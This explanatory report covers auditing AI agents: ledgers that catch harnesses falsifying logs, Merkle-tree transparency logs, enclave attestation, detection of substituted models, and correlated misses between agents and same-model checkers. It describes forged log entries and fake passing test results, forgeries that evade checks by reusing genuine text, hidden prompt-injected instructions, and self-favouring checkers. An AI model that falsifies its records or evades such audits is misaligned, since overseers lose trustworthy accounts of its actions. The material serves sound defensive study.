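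The exemptions need care because a harness could try to pass off false entries as exempt ones. An early draft of one exemption recognised aider's error messages by their wording. The researchers dropped it before use because a harness that falsifies records could copy that wording. The final exemptions depend only on an entry's position in the record and its relation to the model traffic.

### How well the comparison worked

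The comparison went through several tests. The figures for clean records in the table below are for the reverse check.

| Records | Alterations found | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider, falsified while running | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Edited copies of DeepSeek runs | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with later exemptions |
| Edited copies of GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
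| Edited copies of GPT-5.5 runs, two more harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

Most of the 37 false alarms on the DeepSeek runs had one cause. The last tool output of a run often never goes back to the model, so the model side of the ledger has no copy of it, and the reverse check flags it as fabricated. The researchers had decided in advance to exempt this output for one harness, and they extended the exemption to two more after seeing the records. With all the exemptions in place, one clean record was still flagged. An auditor should give that figure less weight, because anyone can remove false alarms by exempting whatever caused them.

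The GPT-5.5 runs are better evidence because Dai and colleagues fixed every rule and exemption before the first run. The comparison found all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions, and the reverse check flagged none of the 84 clean records. The query reported gaps in 15 clean records, all from SWE-agent, but these were real gaps, caused by the dropped tool calls described earlier.

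A check that never raises a false alarm may just be too lax. To rule this out, the researchers compared 199 clean records with the ledger of a run on a different task, and the reverse check flagged every one.

The researchers tested the two remaining harnesses later under the same rules. For one of them, opencode, the scoring script fixed in advance could not read the database export properly and found only 3 of 8 omissions. The researchers then decoded the export and found all 8. The total of 52 of 56 uses that corrected count; with the script as registered, it would be 47.

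Finding no false alarms in 140 clean records is a good result, but the sample is small for a busy operator. If the actual false-alarm rate were 2%, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing none in 140 records. At that rate, an operator with 10,000 runs a day would have to investigate about 200 honest records each day.

The overhead is low. The recorders, the ledger and the query take about 230 lines of code, not counting the rules for each format. The relay added about a millisecond to each model call, and the stored ledger took up 2.8 times as much space as the records it was used to check.

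### Why the ledger needs two sides

If the harness sends the model the same false information that it writes in its own record, a log of model traffic will contain that information too, so comparing the log with the record won't reveal the falsification.

Dai and colleagues built such a harness. It intercepted the output of a failing test and replaced it with a passing result before either the model or the record received it. There was a failing result to replace in 11 of 14 runs, and the model side of the ledger contained the false result each time. When a program finishes, it also returns a number called an *exit code*, which is zero for success and normally something else for failure. The environment side had logged the real exit codes. Comparing them with the record revealed the falsification in all 11 runs and raised no alarm in 14 honest runs.

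Giving a reader the ledger was no substitute for that comparison. In two of these runs, the fault remained at the end. Claude correctly reported this when it had only the harness's record, but when it also had the ledger, which contained false test results, it reported that the agent had fixed the fault.

The environment side is also the only protection for the last tool output of a run. One of the two alterations missed in the GPT-5.5 test changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in that output. An exit code can contradict a false report of success, but it cannot confirm the rest of the text. If a harness changed a figure in the output of a program that finished normally, the exit code would be the same.

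### Where a dishonest harness could still hide

Dai and colleagues tested what a determined forger could do by giving a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger itself, and asking it to insert one false entry into each of 100 records. The reverse check caught all 65 attempts that used newly written text but missed all 35 that reused genuine text from the same run. The check tests only whether a text appears in the ledger, not how many times or when. A harness could therefore repeat a true statement that the tests passed on Monday's code after a change on Tuesday made them fail.

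The researchers wrote a stricter version of the check, in which each ledger entry can be used to verify only one entry in the record. After a one-line repair, it stopped all 50 attempts in a second round, including 19 that re-used genuine text. It also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from cline, where the original check had flagged none, so an operator would have to choose between the two versions.

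Another gap is that the reverse check does not cover the prompts a harness writes, because no second writer records them. A forger who knew this would put false text there. The method also fails if the harness can write to the ledger or reach the model by another route. Nothing prevented this on the primary runs. On the GPT-5.5 runs, the harness could not access the environment side's rows, its only network connection was through the relay, and no attempt to connect elsewhere succeeded.

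All the tasks were short programming jobs with one operator, and the researchers made the forgeries themselves. An agent that negotiates contracts for a week would produce a very different record. Still, the method seems well suited to the fourth email in the teaching case, which the gateway delivered but the agent's log omitted. A log of model traffic would show whether the model's output to the harness included a request to send it, though not whether a person had approved it.

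### What the model provider's copy adds

The operator ran both recorders in this study, and Dai and colleagues assume the operator is honest. But the operator owns the database and can remove the lock that prevents changes to old rows. A client who distrusts the operator therefore has reason to distrust the ledger too, because the party being audited writes it.

The model provider, however, had stored its own copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and the researchers retrieved them. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and both checks produced the same findings from either source. This comparison would have caught an operator that had altered the model calls in its ledger, provided that the copies existed.

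The provider's copies may not exist. In the later runs with cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, although all of those matched. With OpenAI, an operator can also prevent copies from being stored or delete them, but cannot rewrite their contents. According to OpenAI's data rules for developers, its chat-completions service does not keep retrievable copies by default, and it ignores requests to store them for customers with a setting called Zero Data Retention. OpenAI's *Delete chat completion* lets a customer erase a stored copy, while *Update chat completion* allows changes only to the labels attached to it. A client who wants to rely on the provider's copies should have the operator agree to storage in advance, and treat a missing copy as a gap to explain.

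Even a full set of copies covers only the model side. If the operator's harness feeds the model a false test result, the provider will store that false result. The exit codes that would expose it are in the part of the ledger that the operator controls, and the provider has no copy of them.

The provider's copies are useful because the provider is separate from the operator. But when a provider sells a finished agent and runs it on its own servers, it writes the harness's record, the ledger and the stored copies of the calls. Even if all three match, the client has only the provider's word for what the agent did.

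## What signatures, public logs and secure hardware can prove

A client who has only the provider's word for what an agent did can ask for records that the provider could not have falsified undetected. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3, based on whose tampering an auditor could detect. They give separate grades for the auditor's position and for the components the auditor shares with the agent.

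| Grade | Evidence | Who can still falsify it undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | The agent, the operator, the host and the provider |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | The operator, the host and the provider |
| 2 | Signed records in a log with an outside witness | Whoever writes a record, before committing it to the log |
| 3 | Records produced inside attested hardware | The hardware's maker, or an attacker who breaks the hardware |

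At grade 0, an agent might write a monthly report on its own conduct, and nothing ties the report to what happened. The agent cannot edit a grade 1 log, but an administrator can. At grade 2, an outsider holds a checkpoint that *commits* the writer to its records, but those records could have been false from the start. At grade 3, hardware addresses this by confirming which program wrote the record. An audit opinion gets the grade of the weakest record it depends on, so a witnessed delivery log does not raise the grade of a conclusion that also depends on an editable chat transcript.

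Signatures alone do not raise a record to grade 2. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) proposes a signed receipt for every tool call, with the time and hashes of the call's input and result, and describes the actions as independently verifiable. But the signing service runs locally, beside the agent, so an operator that controls the machine can sign whatever it likes, even if the agent cannot reach the key to forge a receipt. The paper's 150 test episodes measured how quickly the system caught misbehaving agents, not whether it could prevent forgery by the operator.

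### How a Merkle tree commits an operator to its records

To check one old entry in a hash chain, an auditor needs every entry between it and the latest checkpoint. A *Merkle tree* makes the check much shorter. Suppose a recorder has written eight entries, one for each email an agent sent. It builds the tree in layers:

- h₁ to h₈ are the hashes of the eight entries.
- h₁₂ is the hash of h₁ and h₂ joined together. The recorder computes h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈ the same way.
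- h₁₂₃₄ is the hash of h₁₂ and h₃₄, and h₅₆₇₈ is the hash of h₅₆ and h₇₈.
- The *root* is the hash of h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈. It changes if anyone changes any entry.

An *inclusion proof* shows that a particular entry is in the tree. For entry 3, the operator gives the client the entry and the hashes h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The client hashes the entry to get h₃, then combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂ to get h₁₂₃₄, and combines that with h₅₆₇₈ to get a root. If this matches the root the client already holds, entry 3 was in the tree when the operator committed to it. A proof for a tree of about a million entries needs only 20 hashes.

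The client never sees the other seven emails, which may belong to other clients. Bindschaedler and colleagues add a separate encryption key for each event, so an operator can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest.

A *consistency proof* shows that the operator has only added entries to a log. Suppose the client saved the root when the log had six entries, which was the hash of h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆. After two more emails are logged, the operator sends h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈. The client hashes h₁₂₃₄ with h₅₆ and gets the old root. It then hashes h₅₆ with h₇₈ to get h₅₆₇₈, hashes h₁₂₃₄ with that, and gets the new root. The first six entries must therefore be the same in both trees. If the operator had rewritten entry 2, no value of h₁₂₃₄ would produce both roots.

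### Why the log needs an outside witness

An operator can pass all these checks and still keep two trees. It could show its client a log in which entry 6 is an email to the client's lawyer, and show a regulator one in which entry 6 is an email to the press. Each would receive a root and valid proofs, so they would discover the deception only by comparing roots.

A *witness* is an outsider that signs each new root after checking that the root is consistent with the last one it signed. If the client and the regulator both require the same witness's signature, the operator can't show them different logs unless the witness colludes. The witness doesn't need to read the emails.

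The working precedent is certificate transparency, which Laurie, Langley and Käsper specified in 2013. A website proves its identity with a certificate, and browsers accept certificates from many authorities. An authority could once give a thief a certificate for a bank's address without the bank finding out. Now authorities submit certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees, and the major browsers reject public certificates without signed promises from log operators to include them. The bank can search the logs for certificates in its name. Laurie, Langley and Käsper asked the parties to exchange the Merkle roots they had seen, but left the method for later.

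These logs are nearly complete because browsers reject certificates that haven't been logged. Agents' emails have no such safeguard, since a newspaper's mail server will accept an email whether or not the sender logged it. An operator could get a similar effect by sending all mail through an outside gateway that delivers only messages with an inclusion proof. The gateway would make the log complete, as long as no mail could bypass it.

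Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain in place of a chosen witness. Their recorder groups events into batches, builds a Merkle tree for each, and hashes each tree's root together with the previous batch's result. Only this 32-byte hash goes on the blockchain. With 100 events per batch, publishing the hashes for 100,000 events cost $2.30, and the whole system added about 48 microseconds per event. They concede that two parties who already agree on an auditor may find an ordinary transparency log or a timestamping service cheaper and simpler.

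The operator can still alter an entry until it publishes the next root, so how often it publishes also matters. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that once an intruder controls the machine, nobody can vouch for the entries the machine writes afterward.

### How a chip vouches for the code it runs

To detect a record that was false from the start, a client needs to know what wrote it. This is the purpose of a *trusted execution environment*, or *enclave*: a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest, with encrypted memory, so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change what runs inside. The client learns what is inside by *remote attestation*. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use a version that works as follows:

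1. The hardware measures the code. As the enclave starts, it hashes the firmware and the image of the program that it loads.
2. The program creates a key pair inside the enclave. The private key never leaves.
3. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement and the program's public key. It uses its own key, which nobody is supposed to be able to extract.
4. The client checks the report. It verifies the signature with the hardware vendor's public key and compares the measurement with the published value for the approved program. If the source code and build instructions are public, the client can rebuild the program and confirm that value.
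5. The client accepts records signed with the program's key. The report ties that key to the measured code, so no other program could have signed them.

In a deployed system, the report would also contain a one-time number, so nobody could pass off an old report as new.

If a client ran these checks on a harness, the provider could no longer swap in a modified version that invents log entries, as Dai and colleagues did with aider. Whether the checks are worth running depends on which faults worry the client. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's numerical model of audits, grade 3 evidence was no better than grade 2 for the first four kinds of fault they considered, which included an operator rewriting its log afterwards. When they added a provider that invents records before committing them, every arrangement below grade 3 scored zero in the worst case. The model's detection rates rest on assumed figures,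 but the zero scores follow from how they define the grades.

The client still has to trust the company that made the hardware. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a shift of trust from the provider's honesty to the manufacturer's integrity. The manufacturer could sign a false report, or its design could have a flaw. Schnabl and colleagues cite published attacks on enclaves, including side channels, which leak secrets through signals such as timing, and memory aliasing, which tricks the processor about where data is stored. A client can refuse reports from flawed versions, but only after someone has found and disclosed the flaw.

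The hardware manufacturer may not be a separate party either. Schnabl and colleagues ran their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where Amazon is both the cloud host and the hardware vendor. That suits a client who distrusts a firm renting Amazon's servers, but not one who distrusts an agent that Amazon sells. The researchers suggest repeating a test on several vendors' hardware, so that each client can choose which vendor to trust. But the secret test questions and model weights would then leak if any one system were compromised.

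### What attested tests have cost

Schnabl and colleagues designed their system for cases where the model provider will not hand over its model and the auditor will not reveal its test questions. Both load their encrypted material into an enclave, which runs the test and publishes a signed statement tying the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the data. They tried it with a small Llama 3.1 model and 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, and compared the cost with that of using ordinary machines.

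| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on general-knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Four cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Graphics processor (GPU), no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same cores without an enclave, and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with ordinary cores, not with the enclave. Most of the expense came from running a language model without a GPU, because this type of enclave did not support one. Memory limits also meant the researchers had to use a compressed (*quantised*) copy of the model, which probably explains part of its lower accuracy.

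Newer GPUs have their own enclaves, which change these figures considerably. Cai and colleagues served a Llama 3 model of similar size on one Nvidia H100 with and without that protection. Throughput fell by 15.4% when the server handled one request at a time, but by only 2.9% with 64 requests at once, which is closer to how a commercial service runs. Lost throughput is therefore a weak reason to refuse attestation for a model that fits on one GPU. The case is less clear for larger models, because Schnabl and colleagues reported in 2025 that the H100's protection did not extend across several GPUs.

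Much less work has gone into attesting a whole agent. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) instead puts an auditing agent in the enclave, where it reads a company's private code and answers an outsider's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries two bits of information, so 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits about the code. Rowstron tried this on 21 published research projects, asking among other things whether the code implemented the system in the paper. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes. As a control, the agent also compared each project with a randomly chosen wrong paper, and it always answered that the code did not match.

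These results concern the auditing agent, not the hardware. Rowstron's computer had no suitable enclave, so the experiment emulated both the enclave and its attestation. The agent also sent what it read to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which ran outside the emulated enclave. Attestation would therefore cover the program that called Gemini but not the model that produced the judgement.

### Whether customers get the model that was tested

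Even a fully independent evaluator can test the wrong model. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. Its announcement gave a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models (quoted in Willison, *Llama 4*). That score came from an "experimental chat version". LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this model was customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The version that people could download ranked 32nd, according to Tsai, *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*.

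Meta had a partial defence. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But in January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he said the team used different models for different benchmarks.

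LMArena and its voters were independent of Meta, but they lacked a link between the model they judged and the one Meta released. If Meta had published a hash of the tested model's weights, anyone could have hashed the released weights and seen that they were different.

The same doubt arises whenever a customer reaches a model over the internet and sees only its text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied resellers that offer leading models without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 such services in use across 187 research papers and tested three. Of 24 model endpoints, 11 failed a check of the model's "fingerprint", its characteristic way of answering set questions. On a medical exam, one Gemini model scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. They caution that a fingerprint match is evidence of a model's identity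 but does not prove it, and that a reseller can switch models after passing the check.

Customers can also test statistically whether two sets of replies came from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect replies to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model. They then count how many positions in two replies hold the same token (a word or part of a word). If k(x, y) is that count, the difference between the reference replies P and the service's replies Q is:

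average k within P + average k within Q − 2 × average k between P and Q

If an endpoint behaves like the trusted copy of the model, replies from the two match each other as often as replies from the same source do, and the test statistic is close to zero. To see how large the statistic gets by chance, the tester computes it many times for pairs of samples that both come from the trusted copy. With about ten replies per prompt, the test caught a median of 77.4% of the altered models in simulations. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in summer 2024 and found that replies from 11 of them differed from those produced by Meta's published weights. Compression, a watermark or a software error can also cause a difference, so it doesn't prove cheating.

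A cheating provider can replace only some of the replies. Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of replies came from a compressed copy, this kind of test did no better than chance. They also describe a provider that recognises test prompts and sends them to the genuine model. *DiFR* (2025) notes that such tests are fundamentally limited because they compare only the overall distribution of replies. If the provider shares the random seed it used, an auditor can check a particular reply against what the claimed model would have produced with that seed.

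*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for partial substitution. It scores each reply by how surprising the claimed model finds it:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Honest providers use different settings, which can make all of a service's replies a little more or less surprising. To correct for this, the test first chooses the *temperature* (the setting that controls a model's randomness) at which the batch's scores centre on zero. It then counts the replies that still score above 3 and flags the service if there are more than honest settings would produce. Across 26 endpoints that the company classed as honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on a GPU.

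When 10% of replies came from another model, the test caught at least 69% of simulated cheats in 13 of 16 setups. The other three all involved an earlier release of the same model. In one of them, with ordinary user settings, the test caught none, even with 400 requests. So the test works well when a provider substitutes a different kind of model, but poorly when it keeps serving an older release of the same one. It also requires a copy of the claimed model's weights, which customers of closed models such as Claude or GPT do not have.

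Attestation could help those customers. In the last step of Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave returns each reply with a signed statement linking the reply, the prompt and the model's hash to the published test score. The customer never sees the weights, but can tell if the provider routes a request elsewhere, because that reply will lack the statement. However, the provider has to agree to run its service this way. The design also lets a provider have a compressed copy tested and then serve the full model, if a signed statement shows that the copy was derived from the full model. That statement does not show that the two behave alike.

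A hash of the weights covers only part of an agent. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) defines an agent by its instructions, tools and credentials as well as its model, and all of these can change while the weights stay the same. An operator could have the document agent tested with its approval step switched on and then switch that step off for customers.

### What an intact record can leave out

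A record can pass every check and still describe only part of an event. Ghanem and Al-Bander take an example from Certisyn, a verification company that reported on its own records. Its software had read 3,413 public web addresses a total of 4,734 times and hashed the content. The company excluded 82 addresses because the software might have read only part of the page. For 74 of them, the reading was exactly 8,388,608 bytes long, the software's limit. The other eight went over the limit when the software decompressed data it had already cut short.

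Each of those hashes was correct for the data the software had read, but it would not have covered the rest of the page even if Certisyn had computed it inside an enclave, signed it and had it witnessed. Checking a page's length was no substitute for checking its content, because 294 of the 298 pages whose hash changed between readings had exactly the same length as before.

Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to carry a *declared scope*, an idea they credit to the same report. The scope records whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the observer left out and why. Without one, an auditor may draw conclusions only about what was observed. They treat scope separately from the four grades because better protection against tampering does not widen what a record covers. In the email case, the gateway's log might be only grade 1 to a client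 who distrusts the whole firm, yet it covered more than the agent's signed log.

A declaration of scope is a claim by whoever writes it, so the client still needs evidence from another source that it is true.

Attestation likewise can identify a program but can't show that it will behave as intended. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a safety-filter package that shipped with most of its rules not loading and gave no warning. A measurement of the package would have matched the published value, because the package was exactly what the vendor had released. An approved agent can also read a malicious instruction in a document and follow it without any change to its code.

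A company audited by Rowstron's AI agent could hide an instruction in its code telling the agent to ignore errors, and Rowstron accepts that the agent cannot avoid reading it. The system keeps a signed transcript of everything the agent read, so a company that cheats this way leaves evidence. That may deter a company that expects to end up in court. But the client could still receive a wrong answer of "true" with a valid signature, and the full transcript is encrypted so that only the audited company can open it.

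Attestation also doesn't prove that the data an enclave receives from outside is true. If the operator's server reports to an attested harness that a user clicked "approve", the harness will record an approval even if the user never clicked. For the record to be evidence that the user approved, the user would have to sign the approval with a key that the operator does not hold.

### Whether cryptography can replace an independent party

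Bindschaedler and colleagues make a strong case that a blockchain can replace a trusted custodian, at least for keeping records safe. A custodian might lose the records or take sides. With their system, anyone who has the disclosed event and its proof can check it against the blockchain, without trusting the operator or agreeing on an intermediary beforehand. This helps when two companies' agents have caused harm together and neither company accepts the other's logs.

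The parties still have to agree beforehand on which blockchain account belongs to the recorder. They also have to agree on who will keep the events, because the blockchain holds only their fingerprints. If the operator deletes the events or refuses to disclose them, the other company can prove only that a record once existed.

Another approach is to prove the computation itself with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which can show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model or depending on a chip maker. Cai and colleagues report that the overhead for large models is substantial, and Ghanem and Al-Bander consider the technique not ready for production with the most capable models. Even with low overhead, a proof would show only that the calculation was correct, not whether the agent should have sent the email.

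How much cryptography can prove depends on the claim. If the client trusts the hardware, an outsider can add little to an attested run showing that "the model with this hash scored 51.4% on this test". The attested run may be better than an ordinary independent evaluation, because an evaluator could be given the wrong model, as LMArena was. But to verify that a person approved every external email in March, someone has to decide what counts as approval, find every route by which email can leave, and make sure that the approvals come from people.

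Someone also has to read the attested code. If the operator writes the harness and publishes the expected measurement, a match shows only that the operator ran the program it said it would run. A harness that never logs browser uploads would still match. Few clients have the staff to study the source code themselves, so the rest have to rely on someone who has.

In Schnabl and colleagues' design, an auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the data before anything enters the enclave. If the model's provider wrote the test instead, the enclave would produce an equally valid proof of a score on questions the provider had chosen.

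## When the checker uses the same model as the agent

An outside firm that has to read a harness's code and a month of logs will probably use an AI model for much of the reading. If it uses the same model as the agent, its opinion may not be independent, even though the firm is separate from the operator. Suppose a document in the agent's folder contains a hidden instruction to treat any click in the chat window as an approval. If the agent's model follows that instruction, a checker built on the same model may follow it too. Other *shared components*, such as tools, safeguards or hosting, can cause the same problem. For example, if the checker and the agent share a mail tool that cuts off long attachments, it will hide the same pages from both.

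Engineers call this *common-cause failure*, in which a main part and its backup fail together for the same reason. They studied it in software long before anyone used AI models as auditors.

### Programs that failed on the same inputs

*N-version programming* is a method for making critical software more reliable. Several people or teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the majority answer is used. The expected benefit depends on the assumption that programs written separately also fail independently.

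In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar signals justified launching an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs.

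Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of inputs with shared failures would have been about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Several students had made the same mistakes without contact with each other. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student covered only one of those cases. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37, and the first failed whenever the second did. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, often from both universities. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had set. They warned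 that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but did not reject it.

AI agents show the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five coding agents running 23 models, and 48 of the agents' 69 programs passed the entry tests. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 inputs, against an expected 115. Many had computed the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them. Changing the vendor often made no difference. In 158 pairs of programs from different coding agents, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

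Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. That comparison slightly overstates the benefit, because one very poor program accounts for more than half of the 387, and a vote easily corrects one bad program. A vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested voting among three or five programs across 224 problems and twelve models. Voting achieved 43 to 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, it achieved less than 30%. So a second opinion from the same model helps, but less than one from a different model.

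### How many opinions a panel of AI judges gives

Checking work is a different task from writing programs, and the closest evidence on it comes from *AI judges*, models that grade answers or label text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel:

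effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The measured r was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

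When all nine AI checkers on the panel agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Nine independent checkers of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time when they all agreed, so a client who sees nine AI checkers agree could easily be far too confident. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still gave only as much information as 2.7 independent judges, and on a different task with fixed right answers, it gave as much as 2.0. People's errors are correlated too, though less so. Kohli estimates that ten human labels carry as much information as four to six independent ones.

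Using a checker from another vendor helps little in these data. Kohli found a correlation of about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim, using simple classifiers trained to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, choosing the second model from another family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

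Better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree with each other when both were wrong, as were models from the same developer. Chen studied 67 more recent models from 21 providers in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026). In one comparison, every model was wrong on the same 5.2% of the questions, so no vote among them could have produced a right answer to those questions. A statistical model that already allowed for correlation had predicted 2.3%.

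### Whether a model goes easy on its own work

A model that checks its own output may also favour it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that models rated their own texts above others that people considered equally good. The preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own writing. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews later studies, which found that models acting as judges also favour other models from their own family.

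Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, think that much of this apparent favouritism comes from the judge's uncertainty. A judge shows harmful bias when it prefers its own wrong answer, but it also finds those questions hard, so it may be guessing. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and measured how much more often the judge chose its own. By this measure, about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

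In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) kept the action the same and changed only where it appeared in the conversation. Models rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier step than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one test, this made a model five times more likely to approve code that had followed a malicious instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave an email that leaked confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just sent the email itself. Telling a model outright that it had written something had little effect.

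An operator can therefore reduce this bias simply by having the checker start a new conversation. The operator should also test the checker on actions the same model has just taken, because Khullar and colleagues found that tests on ready-made examples can make a checker look more reliable than it is.

Their results also include some of the best evidence for same-model checking. In a new conversation, GPT-5's ratings separated its own working code from its faulty code almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the code in the same reply. A model can evidently detect some mistakes that it could not avoid making. But a new conversation doesn't supply missing knowledge, and a model that has misinterpreted a firm's approval policy may well misinterpret it again.

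### The chance that the agent and the checker both miss a fault

Let a be the probability that the agent misses a fault, c the probability that the checker misses it, and r the correlation between their misses. Then:

probability that both miss = a × c + r × √(a(1 − a) × c(1 − c))

The first term is the probability that both would miss the fault if their misses were independent. The second is the probability added by the correlation. If each misses 10% of faults, 1% of faults get past both when r is 0 and 10% when r is 1, in which case the checker adds nothing.

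The formula explains why changing vendors had so little effect in the study by Gorbett and colleagues. With both miss rates at 10%, lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving the checker's miss rate instead, with r still at 0.36, reduces them to 2.9%. A client should therefore ask how accurate a checker is as well as who made its model, because a less accurate checker can be the worse choice even if its model is unrelated to the agent's.

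Ghanem and Al-Bander also model where the correlation comes from. They borrow the *beta factor* from reliability engineering, which is the share of misses that have a cause common to both parties. Suppose the agent and the checker each miss 10% of faults, and 90% of those misses have a common cause. For 10,000 faults, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The agent misses 1,000 faults. Of these, 900 have a common cause, so the checker misses them too.
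2. The agent misses the other 100 on its own. They come from the 9,100 faults that no common cause affects, so its miss rate among those is about 1.1%.
3. The checker has the same 1.1% miss rate among those 9,100, but its misses there are independent. It therefore misses about one of the agent's 100 and catches 99.
4. The checker has caught 99 of the 1,000 faults that the agent missed, or 9.9%.
5. If the team running the checker has a 0.6 chance of reporting a fault it has caught, about 59 of the 1,000 reach the reader, or 5.9%.

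With fully independent misses, the checker would have caught 900 of the 1,000, and the team would have reported 540.

In this model, adding more checkers with the same components catches almost no more faults, because all of them miss the same 900. A single checker with the same 10% miss rate and no common causes would miss only 100. However, the model assumes that faults with a common cause defeat every checker with the same components. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that the resulting floor on missed faults is therefore an upper bound, and they credit this point to Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations.

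Misses can also be correlated because some faults are harder to spot than others, as with the students' geometry. In that case, each extra checker has some chance of finding a hard fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander compared the two explanations using a correlation of about 0.44 they derived from Kohli's panel. Nine reviewers together would still miss 4.64% of faults if common causes explain the correlation, but only 0.94% if differences in difficulty explain it. Data on pairs of reviewers fit both explanations equally well, so only tests with three or more reviewers could show which is closer to the truth.

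### Grading an audit by its weakest part

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade the auditor's position, the evidence, and the "substrate", which is their term for the components that the auditor shares with the agent, each from 0 to 3. The table shows each substrate grade, the common-cause share they assume for it, and the proportion of the agent's missed faults that a checker would then catch.

| Grade | What the checker shares with the agent | Assumed common-cause share | Missed faults caught |
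|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same model version, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting | 90% | 9.9% |
| 1 | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different model version | 70% | 29.0% |
| 2 | At most a cloud host | 46% | 50.9% |
| 3 | No AI component, and a separate route to the data | 5% | 85.9% |

If the vendor won't disclose which components it uses, the audit gets at most grade 1. This matters to anyone who buys a finished agent, because the buyer may not know which model it uses.

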